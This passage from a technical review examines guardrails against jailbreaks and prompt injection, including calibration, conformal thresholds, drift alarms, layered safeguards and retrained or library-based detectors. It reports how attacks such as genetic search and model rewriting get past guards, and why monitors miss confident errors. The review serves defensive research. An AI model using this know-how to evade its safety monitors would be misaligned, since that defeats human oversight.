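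The same temperature would also miscalibrate the scores on ordinary traffic. With 9,900 harmless prompts added, the guard is right 99.4% of the time, so a confidence of 0.67 would raise the ECE from 0.024 to about 0.33. Fitting the temperature on all 10,000 texts would give a value of about 0.7, which would make the guard more confident and lower the missed jailbreaks' scores from 0.03 to 0.006. A single temperature can't suit both kinds of traffic, and the operator doesn't know in advance which kind a prompt belongs to.

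Temperature scaling works when the texts used for fitting resemble those the guard will judge. When Liu and colleagues fitted Llama Guard's temperature on 100 prompts from WildGuardMix's training data, its ECE on WildGuardMix fell from 28.6% to 19.9%. The temperature fitted on XSTest lowered it only to 26.0%. In Hu's tests on general-purpose models, both halves of the data came from the same benchmarks, and the best temperature for four of the models varied by only about 0.3 to 0.4 between random splits. In *PIDS-Bench*, scaling cut a fine-tuned DeBERTa detector's ECE from 1.1% to 0.5%, but the detector still blocked the same number of harmless prompts with suspicious wording.

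In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling on a much larger set of attacks. Their 47,611 test inputs, 88% of them attacks, cover direct and hidden prompt injections, disguised text and harmless prompts that look suspicious. They fitted the temperatures on a separate set of 2,000 examples. Scaling reduced the ECE of the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model from 0.821 to 0.571 and raised the average score of its missed attacks from 0.011 to 0.287. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model missed the same 39,119 attacks (93%) before and after scaling. Because those attacks score below 0.5 at any temperature, no temperature could have brought the ECE below about 0.36.

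Temperature scaling can even raise the ECE. Lan and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 as a judge that stated a probability of attack. A temperature fitted on separate data raised its ECE from 0.221 to 0.269, although its average cross-entropy improved. The test data were prompt injections in an artificial mixture, so the exact figures won't carry over to jailbreaks in ordinary traffic, but temperature scaling will still be unable to change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5.

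### Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer

A guard can block texts with high scores, pass those with low scores, and send the rest to a slower but more accurate reviewer. Calibrated scores suit this kind of abstention because they let an operator choose which texts to send on by their probability of being harmful.

Lan and colleagues measured what share of inputs a detector would have to send to the GPT-5.5 judge for the whole system to miss no more than 1% of attacks. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had to send 91.9%, and two other detectors slightly more. At those rates, the systems also blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs. Sending so many inputs avoids few calls to the judge, which took 3.9 seconds per input on average, compared with 0.04 seconds for Prompt-Guard-2.

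The false positives come mainly from the reviewer. Lan and colleagues set its threshold very low, at 0.053, and it blocked 98.6% of the harmless texts used for tuning. A higher threshold would block fewer harmless inputs.

Even with a better reviewer, the order in which inputs reach it would remain a problem. The detector sends the inputs with scores nearest to 0.5 first, so an attack that it scores at 0.01 is among the last to be reviewed. Temperature scaling doesn't help either, because it moves all the scores towards 0.5 without changing which are nearest. Because abstention catches low-confidence mistakes, it can miss the many high-confidence mistakes that a guard makes on attacks.

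### A guarantee based on recorded attacks

Conformal prediction can guarantee an error rate without relying on the scores as probabilities. It uses the same ranking argument as a threshold set on harmless prompts. An operator can limit the share of attacks missed by applying the method to recorded attacks instead of harmless prompts.

An operator who has 99 recorded attacks and wants to block 95% of future ones can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score among the recorded attacks. A new attack from the same source then has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through. Even a poor guard can achieve this rate, but only with a threshold so low that it also blocks most harmless prompts.

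Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, apply this to multi-turn conversations. Their system scores each turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses the threshold. It guarantees that a chosen share of malicious conversations end before the user sees a harmful response. They tested it on attacks generated by a language model using 13 multi-turn strategies, and on replayed attacks written by human red-teamers. Across 78 combinations of dataset, setting and classifier, they found no violation of the guarantee, and in one set-up it held with only 15 recorded conversations.

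A system has to end more harmless conversations to stop some kinds of attack than to stop others. Zhang and colleagues chose the best version of their system for each dataset and set its threshold to end 5% of harmless conversations. At that threshold, the system let a harmful response through in 3% to 13% of the conversations with the language-model attacker, but in 20% to 47% of those based on human attacks. To promise that 95% of the human attacks would fail, an operator would have to end far more than 5% of harmless conversations.

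The guarantee also depends on new attacks coming from the same source as the recorded ones, and a new attack family breaks that condition. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold on some strategies and tested it on others, the promised rate held in most cases but not all. They name the constant development of new jailbreaks as a main limitation. The method is therefore most useful against attacks the operator has already seen and, to a lesser extent, for stating precisely what the operator is assuming.

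Conf-Guard also measures how unfamiliar a text is, which a softmax score leaves out. It converts each text into a vector of numbers and takes the average distance to the five nearest texts in a harmless reference set. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the best of several versions, which use this distance and a classifier's score in different ways, let fewer attacks through than any of the classifiers alone. Unfamiliarity is therefore a useful extra signal for these attacks, but it could also count against harmless users who write in an unusual way, as happened with guards that had learned to flag odd formatting.

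### An alarm for changes in the scores

An operator who can't predict the next attack might at least want to know that the traffic has changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that needs no labels. It stores a reference sample of scores from normal traffic, keeps a sliding window of the most recent scores, and compares the two with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

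$$D = \sup_x \left| \hat{F}_{\text{recent}}(x) - \hat{F}_{\text{ref}}(x) \right|$$

$\hat{F}(x)$ is the share of scores at or below *x*, so *D* is the largest difference between the reference and recent shares at any score. If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.5 but only 40% of the recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.55. To choose the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of normal traffic, recorded the largest *D* in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

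Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. Leong did 800 runs, covering four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 inputs. The monitor reacted to every shift, and all the unsuccessful runs involved false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream.

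The delay depended on both the classifier and the shift. When harmful prompts were paraphrased, the monitor raised an alarm after about 28 to 35 inputs for two small DeBERTa-based classifiers, but after 70 to 86 for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. When prompts had optimised suffixes, the delay was 28 inputs for Llama Guard 3 and longest, at 37, for one of the DeBERTa classifiers. An operator would therefore need to test the monitor on the guard in use.

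These results reveal little about whether the classifiers had become less accurate. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a classifier that recognised every attack would produce a sudden run of high scores and set off the alarm. Leong says that the benchmark measures a change in the scores, not a loss of accuracy. In one of the five conditions, the software cut off two thirds of the texts before their harmful passage began. The classifiers received only unusual harmless text in those cases, and the monitor still raised alarms.

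The opposite case is more worrying for an operator, because the alarm is least sensitive to the attacks that the guard misses most confidently. The guard in the 100-jailbreak example gives its 60 missed attacks the same score as harmless prompts. If such jailbreaks made up a tenth of the traffic, only about four scores in every 100 would change, and *D* would be about 0.04. Leong's alarm threshold was about 0.29 in one set-up. In a small test consistent with this reasoning, which used 22 attacks that had already fooled one of the classifiers, the monitor of that classifier's scores failed to detect the change in 38 of 40 runs.

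Attacks that do change the scores can still go unnoticed if they are rare. In a simulation, they had to make up 20% of traffic before the KS monitor detected them in at least 80% of runs. A method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate when attacks made up 4% of traffic, but it needed about 930 inputs.

The other difficulty is false alarms, which the monitor raised on 2% to 9.5% of the unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. At those rates, a service handling 100,000 messages a day, in streams of 500, would get 4 to 19 false alarms a day. Leong's estimate may be too low because the unchanged streams shared prompts with the data used to set the threshold. When harmless traffic included a wider range of sources, such as creative writing and computer code, the false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm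 threshold on representative traffic brought it down to 2.6%. CUSUM's behaviour on the same mixed traffic is unclear, since one run raised alarms on every stream and another showed almost no change.

### What to do after an alarm

Leong also tested an automatic response to an alarm, in which the classifier abstains when it can't settle on one label. This uses conformal prediction with both labels:

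1. For each of 300 labelled calibration texts, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1.
2. Find the value that about 90% of these results do not exceed.
3. For a new text, keep each label whose own result is no higher than that value.
4. If exactly one label remains, use it. If both or neither remain, abstain.

Coverage is the share of texts whose correct label remains. The target was 90%, but coverage fell well below that in most cases after the traffic changed. On paraphrased harmful prompts, it fell from 91% to about 40% for the DeBERTa classifier and from 89% to about 18% for Llama Guard 3. This can happen when a classifier confidently misses a harmful text. A harmful text with a score of 0.03, for example, keeps the label "safe" and loses "unsafe", so the classifier doesn't abstain.

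The usual remedy is to give more weight to the calibration texts that most resemble the new traffic. To estimate the resemblance, Leong trained a simple classifier to tell old texts from new ones using the safety classifier's internal representations. Each calibration text's weight depends on the simple classifier's odds that the text is new, and is kept between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four safety classifiers, this weighting had almost no effect. Their representations contain 768 to 4,096 numbers per text, and there were only a few hundred texts, so the simple classifier told the two groups apart perfectly and gave every calibration text the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights are the same as no weighting, so coverage rose by at most 10 points, and usually by much less. The simple classifier can overfit like this even without a shift. When Leong split one set of normal texts into two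 random groups, it was 94% accurate on its training data for one of the three safety classifiers, but could do no better than chance on other texts.

Compressing the representations to 32 numbers restored a useful range of weights. Coverage on real jailbreak prompts from public collections then rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not check whether the compression restores coverage on other shifts.

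Those gains may be less useful than they look, because a classifier can reach 100% coverage by always keeping both labels and never making a decision. Leong did not measure how often the classifiers abstained. The calibration texts were also all harmless, while the new texts were all labelled harmful. Reweighting harmless examples can't show how a guard scores harmful ones, so the higher coverage may come mostly from keeping both labels more often.

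### Guards trained to give better probabilities

All of these methods start from a finished guard. Two guards from 2026 try to produce better probabilities in the first place.

Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well each label explains a text, from a masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The guard hides a random 15% of the text and measures how well it can predict the hidden part, first with the label "unsafe" attached and then with "safe". It repeats this for three random selections and averages the results. The difference between the two log-probabilities takes the place of the logit gap:

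$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe}), \qquad p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE (8.75%), Brier score and cross-entropy of the 13 guards tested. But WildGuard was better calibrated on XSTest's prompts and on the BeaverTails responses, and LLaDA-Guard's ECE ranged from 1.9% to 16.0% across the seven datasets.

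Those datasets are ordinary moderation benchmarks, and Lek and colleagues didn't separately test the guard against jailbreak attacks. They warn that their results don't guarantee robustness to adaptive jailbreaks or to every kind of distribution shift. The guard also needs more computing power because it scores each text six times, while a conventional guard typically scores it once.

ProbGuard predicts whether a partly written response will turn out to be harmful. Huang and colleagues set the soft training label for each partial response to the share of its 16 completions that a separate judge model found to end harmfully. ProbGuard learns to predict that share from the prompt and the target model's probabilities for its 50 most likely tokens at each step.

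ProbGuard's average ECE was 3.7%, compared with 13.1% for the best competitor, a version of Qwen3Guard that checks responses as they appear. The comparison favours ProbGuard because its test prompts came from the same three collections as its training prompts, and the same judge model seems to have supplied the correct answers in both training and testing.

Huang and colleagues also trained a version that was given only the words of the response, without the target model's probabilities. It was about as well calibrated as the full version on two of the three target models, with an ECE of 1.8% against the full version's 2.5% on one and 0.6% against 0.7% on the other, and somewhat worse on the third. The improvement therefore probably comes more from the soft training targets, or from training on this particular task, than from the probabilities.

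Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard against six jailbreak attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on requests from two collections that they had not used for training. With Qwen3-8B as the target model, the average attack success rate was 46% with no guard, 2.4% with Llama Guard 3 and 0.75% with ProbGuard. This is good evidence that ProbGuard can stop attacks it was apparently not trained on, but they did not report its calibration on those attacks. They also gave no false positive rate on harmless prompts, so an operator can't tell how much of the improvement comes from a stricter guard.

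Training can improve calibration even when that isn't its goal. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training guards to give the same score to different wordings of the same text. The resulting guards were at least roughly as well calibrated as the originals after temperature scaling. Such training might help against jailbreaks that only reword a request, but a paraphrase is a much milder change than a cipher or a multi-turn conversation.

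A prompt-injection test by Lan and colleagues gives some idea of how well training for calibration works on a difficult mixture of attacks. One of the models tested was Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe trained to give calibrated probabilities for automated decisions. Jev ranked attacks above harmless inputs better than Prompt-Guard-2 did, with an AUROC of 0.871 against 0.757 for the larger version. But Jev's ECE was 0.541, barely below Prompt-Guard-2's 0.571 after temperature scaling, and it missed 65% of the attacks at a cut-off of 0.5. Prompt-Guard-2 had an advantage in the ECE comparison because its temperature was fitted on similar data, while Jev's probabilities were not adjusted.

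## Do combined or regularly retrained guardrails close the gaps?

Combining or retraining guardrails helps, but neither has closed every gap. A second guard helps only if it catches attacks the first one misses, and it usually blocks more harmless messages too. Weekly retraining kept one detector accurate for months while attacks changed slowly, but that detector caught only 10% to 14% of two kinds of attack it had never seen. Anthropic's classifiers have the strongest record against human attackers, but only on a narrow set of dangerous topics.

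### How misses and false alarms combine

Suppose two guards check every prompt and the system blocks it if either one objects. An attack gets through only if both guards miss it. If they miss shares *a* and *b* of an attack family, the share that both miss must satisfy

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ \text{joint miss rate}\ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

The joint rate is highest when the worse guard misses everything the better guard misses, and lowest when their misses overlap as little as possible. It equals *ab* if the errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one guard doesn't change the probability of a miss by the other.

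If two guards miss 50% and 36% of the attacks in a family, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 36%, and is 18% if their misses are independent. If they miss 98% and 96%, both will miss between 94% and 96%, so combining them helps little, however different they are.

Combining guards also increases false alarms, because one flag is enough to block a harmless message. Four independent guards that each block 5% of harmless prompts will together block 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If the guards aren't independent, the total could be as low as 5%, if all four flag the same prompts, or as high as 20%, if no two flag the same prompt. Keeping the total at 5% would require each of four independent guards to block only about 1.3%, which means raising thresholds and missing more attacks.

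### Seven safeguards around one model

Operators often add guardrails because they assume that different mechanisms fail on different inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested this assumption with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. Five are a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two probes that read Vicuna's activations, a filter for improbable text and a filter for odd tokens. The other two change how Vicuna responds. One is a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the other is an aggregator that runs Vicuna on several scrambled copies of the prompt and follows the majority.

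Their main attack is a genetic search. It surrounds each of 100 harmful requests with sentences from a fixed pool and keeps recombining the versions that work best. For two safeguards that judge the same prompts, the joint miss rate depends on the correlation ρ between their misses:

$$\text{joint miss rate} = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

If two guards miss 50% and 36% of attacks, the share that both miss is 0.18 + 0.24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. This share can't exceed 0.36, the lower of the two miss rates, and it reaches that limit when ρ is 0.75.

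Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that researchers confuse three measures of shared failure:

- whether the same harmful *requests* get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a new prompt for each;
- whether two safeguards miss the same *prompts*, which is what the formula describes;
- how often an attacker succeeds against the *assembled system*, which is what an operator faces.

Operators can't use this experiment to tell which safeguards share a weakness. On requests, the correlations between the six safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and accounting for this removed 71% of the average correlation.

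The guard model blocked 786 of 800 finished attack prompts, while the two probes and the two text filters each blocked between 0 and 30. Those four missed mostly the same prompts because each missed almost all of them, as in the example of guards that miss 98% and 96%.

The system combining all seven safeguards let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone, a difference of two successes in 300 attempts. On 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate was 8% for Vicuna with no safeguard, 26% with the guard model alone, and 83% with all seven safeguards. Ordinary users would trigger fewer refusals than these prompts did, but the increase over the guard model alone is still far out of proportion to the benefit.

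Testing safeguards separately also made the whole system look better than it was. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six safeguards other than the guard model one at a time, 47% of the requests got past all six, but the six together let through 57% of attacks. Similarly, at least one of the seven safeguards refused 60% of the harmless prompts when tested separately, but the combined system refused 83%. The extra refusals arose because the refusal prompt and the aggregator both change the target model's behavior, and so they interact. Adding up separate error rates works only for guards that judge a text without altering it.

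### The same guard against a second attack

The guard model's 3% result depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests with an attack in which a language model rewrites the request after reading the target model's reply. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Safeguard | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
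| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |

The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request and the rewriting attack only 24, which probably explains why rewriting was weaker against the unguarded model. This difference can't explain why rewriting did better against the guard model, though, and with more attempts it might have got past the guard more than 19% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard detects the framing sentences as a jailbreak attempt, whereas rewriting makes the request itself look harmless. Llama Guard had the same weakness against fluent rewriting in Xu and colleagues' tests.

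They also note that 81% of the rewriting attempts failed against the guard model. But 78% failed with no guard at all, so the guard seems to have added very little protection. The comparison puts the guard at a slight disadvantage, because each search against a safeguard started with the prompts found in the search against the unguarded model.

The refusal prompt had the reverse pattern. It did nothing against the genetic search but cut the success rate of rewriting from 22% to 7%. Pairing it with the guard model might therefore cover both attacks, which is the study's best argument for combining safeguards, but Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test attacks on that pair. The pair would also refuse many harmless requests, since the refusal prompt alone raised refusals on the harmless lookalikes from 8% to 39%.

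### Training on a wide range of generated attacks

Another approach is to train one system on much broader data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generates requests and responses for each rule, and software then translates, paraphrases and disguises them with known jailbreak techniques. A language model also generates new attacks, including multi-turn ones, from descriptions of existing techniques. The researchers use this material to train one classifier to check prompts and another to check responses.

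The resulting system refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and increased computing costs by 23.7%. Some of the attempts were new, but the training data deliberately covers known techniques, so held-out attempts may still belong to familiar families.

Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions from an earlier prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a single method that drew answers to all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. The prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later system, so an operator can't expect both this robustness and the 0.38% figure.

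Anthropic has since changed the design several times. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four versions under attack by paid red-teamers. A single attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it draws detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
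|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for prompt and response together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system uses the least compute and has the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities, but red-teamers found only one, which is too few to rank it. At the first system's rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts, so finding one could be luck. The evidence is better for the three newer designs taken together, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first system. This comparison is still rough because the protected models, questions and rewards changed between rounds.

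These tests simulate a determined attacker better than a fixed benchmark does, because the red-teamers could choose any family of attack and adapt it to the system. They provide little evidence about fraud, harassment or other topics outside the classifiers' rules. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with a lot of effort and automated tools. In about 1,700 hours of testing the fourth system, red-teamers found no single attack that made it answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

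### Averaging scores instead of counting objections

The cheapest Anthropic system combines its two parts differently from a system that blocks at any objection. The probe watches all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier. Everything else goes through without a second check, so attacks that the probe fails to escalate are lost whatever the classifier would have said. This is why the first stage needs a low threshold. For the traffic it does escalate, the system averages the two logits:

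$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

With a single threshold on the average, the operator has one false positive rate to control, and the two parts' false alarms don't simply add up. But a confident mistake by one part can outweigh a correct score from the other. If the probe gives an attack a score of 0.88 and the classifier gives it 0.03, the combined score is about 0.39. A threshold of 0.5 would let the attack through, whereas a system that blocked an input if either part flagged it would have stopped the attack.

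On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers, a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores let through fewer attacks than either score alone when all three were set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of user conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. They chose the best weights on the same exchanges they used for the test, which usually makes results look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well.

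Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes, by contrast, added almost nothing under attack. Each read a single layer of the model and judged only the prompt, and the attacker searched for prompts that evaded them. Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads every layer and follows the response as the model writes it, but the recorded exchanges were not written to evade it. Averaging may therefore help less against an attacker who adapts to both parts.

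### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Even a guard with broad training data can miss more jailbreaks as attackers change their wording. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of data and did not retrain it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

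They then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. Each week, the current version labeled the new prompts, and the next version was trained on everything collected so far as if those labels were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% without retraining. Retraining with human labels gave the same detection rate of 99.7%.

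Self-labelling works only if most of the labels are right. With one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, and monthly retraining, the self-labelling detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%. It caught 95.5% without retraining and 99.8% when retrained on human labels. If the detector confidently classifies a new attack as harmless, the attack enters the training data with that label, and the next version is trained on the error.

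The dataset also makes the task fairly easy. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on one website, each combined with many harmful requests, so most weeks repeat templates from earlier weeks. Piet and colleagues used the votes each template received to simulate how often people used it. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector.

The results were very different for attacks from outside the dataset. Piet and colleagues generated prompts with GCG and AutoDAN and kept those that drew a harmful response. The retrained detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN ones.

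Their second method, active monitoring, caught 79% and 51%. When a response looks harmful, a language model separates the jailbreak's wording from the request inside it. The monitor then combines that wording with ten other harmful requests and counts the kinds of harm in the new responses. If it finds five or more, it classifies the wording as a jailbreak. The method tests the wording's effect on a model, so it doesn't need to recognise the wording itself. However, it is slower and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues propose it mainly as a way to bring new attacks to human analysts, who could add them to the detector's training data.

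Forgetting was not a serious risk here because every retraining used all the earlier data, but this makes retraining more expensive each week. When Piet and colleagues tried to save money by retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least sure about, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector they never retrained.

### Flagging unfamiliar prompts and learning from them

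Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, try to avoid the problem of wrong labels by first asking whether a prompt is unfamiliar. Their guard is a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It turns each prompt into a vector *f*(*x*) and measures the distance to the average "safe" prompt and the average "unsafe" prompt in its training data:

$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

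Here $\mu_c$ is the average vector for class *c*, and Σ describes how the training prompts spread around their class averages. A deviation counts for more in directions where ordinary prompts vary little. In the best-performing setting, the guard flags a prompt if its distance to the nearer average exceeds 99% of the distances in the training data.

The test used 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts, some safe and some unsafe. The guard flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct, which implies that it also flagged about 33 (3.5%) of the ordinary prompts. Yang and colleagues had trained it on 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text, so it had already encountered the general features of jailbreaks.

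The guard then trains on flagged prompts one at a time, updating only a small set of added parameters. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates per attack. Prompts in Base64 (a standard text encoding) and in Zulu took longer.

These updates used only real attacks, but in live traffic they would also include harmless requests flagged by mistake. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks and the guard flagged harmless requests at the same 3.5% rate, it would flag about 96 attacks and 340 harmless requests. Unless someone checked the flags, more than three quarters of the updates would train the guard to treat a harmless request as unsafe.

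Yang and colleagues checked for forgetting by retesting the guard on the ordinary prompts. Its F1 stayed at about 85%, changing by no more than 0.4 points. When they updated all the parameters instead, the F1 was 80.0%, and the guard caught every jailbreak. Two thirds of the ordinary prompts are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 80.3% for the unsafe class. If that is the F1 they report, the fully retrained guard may have learned to flag every prompt. They do not report a false positive rate on the 314 safe prompts, which would show whether it did.

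They also trained a single guard on all ten attacks in sequence, and it caught 100% of each. But they tested each attack only right after the updates for that attack, so the result doesn't show whether the guard still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth.

### Looking attacks up in a library

A guard can also learn new attacks without retraining if it looks them up. In *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini compares each prompt with a library of about 2,400 recorded jailbreaks and with summaries of 30 research papers on attacks. A second check compares the target model's response with about 900 recorded responses to jailbreaks. Adding an entry to the library doesn't change the language model, so it can't cause the forgetting that retraining can.

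The system detected 93% to 94% of jailbreaks across three target models, compared with 69% to 73% for Llama Guard 4. It did worst on PAIR attacks, in which another language model rewrites the request, detecting 70.0% to 76.9% of them depending on the target model.

It also blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. ChatGPT generated these prompts, and real users' messages would probably be more varied. One blocked prompt asked for a one-day itinerary in Rome. It matched a library entry that was also an apparently harmless itinerary request, so some of the false alarms come from mistakes in the public collections that fill the library.

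Chang and colleagues did not deliberately hold out any attacks in this main test. The library contains summaries of the papers that introduced GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, and actual GCG and PAIR prompts. Two of the tested sources, GPTFuzz and WildJailbreak, are not listed as library sources, and the system detected 100% and 87.5% of their prompts, respectively. The library may still contain similar prompts, since it includes jailbreaks gathered from online communities. The 93% to 94% therefore mostly measures how well the system recognises known attacks. The system did worst on PAIR, even though the library covers it.

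In a second experiment, which comes closer to testing unfamiliar attacks, Chang and colleagues emptied the library and let the system add any prompt that the first check missed but the response check caught. The first check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 adversarial prompts. The system needed only a few examples to detect attacks built on a fixed template, but its detection of TAP and PAIR remained much weaker because their wording varies more.

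This kind of learning depends on the response check, which adds a prompt to the library only if it flags the answer as harmful. Chang and colleagues tested both checks with the full library, using jailbreaks that had drawn unsafe answers from one target model. The first check missed 13.7% of them, and the response check caught only 15.9% of those misses. At that rate, about five in six successful attacks that get past the first check would never be added to the library.
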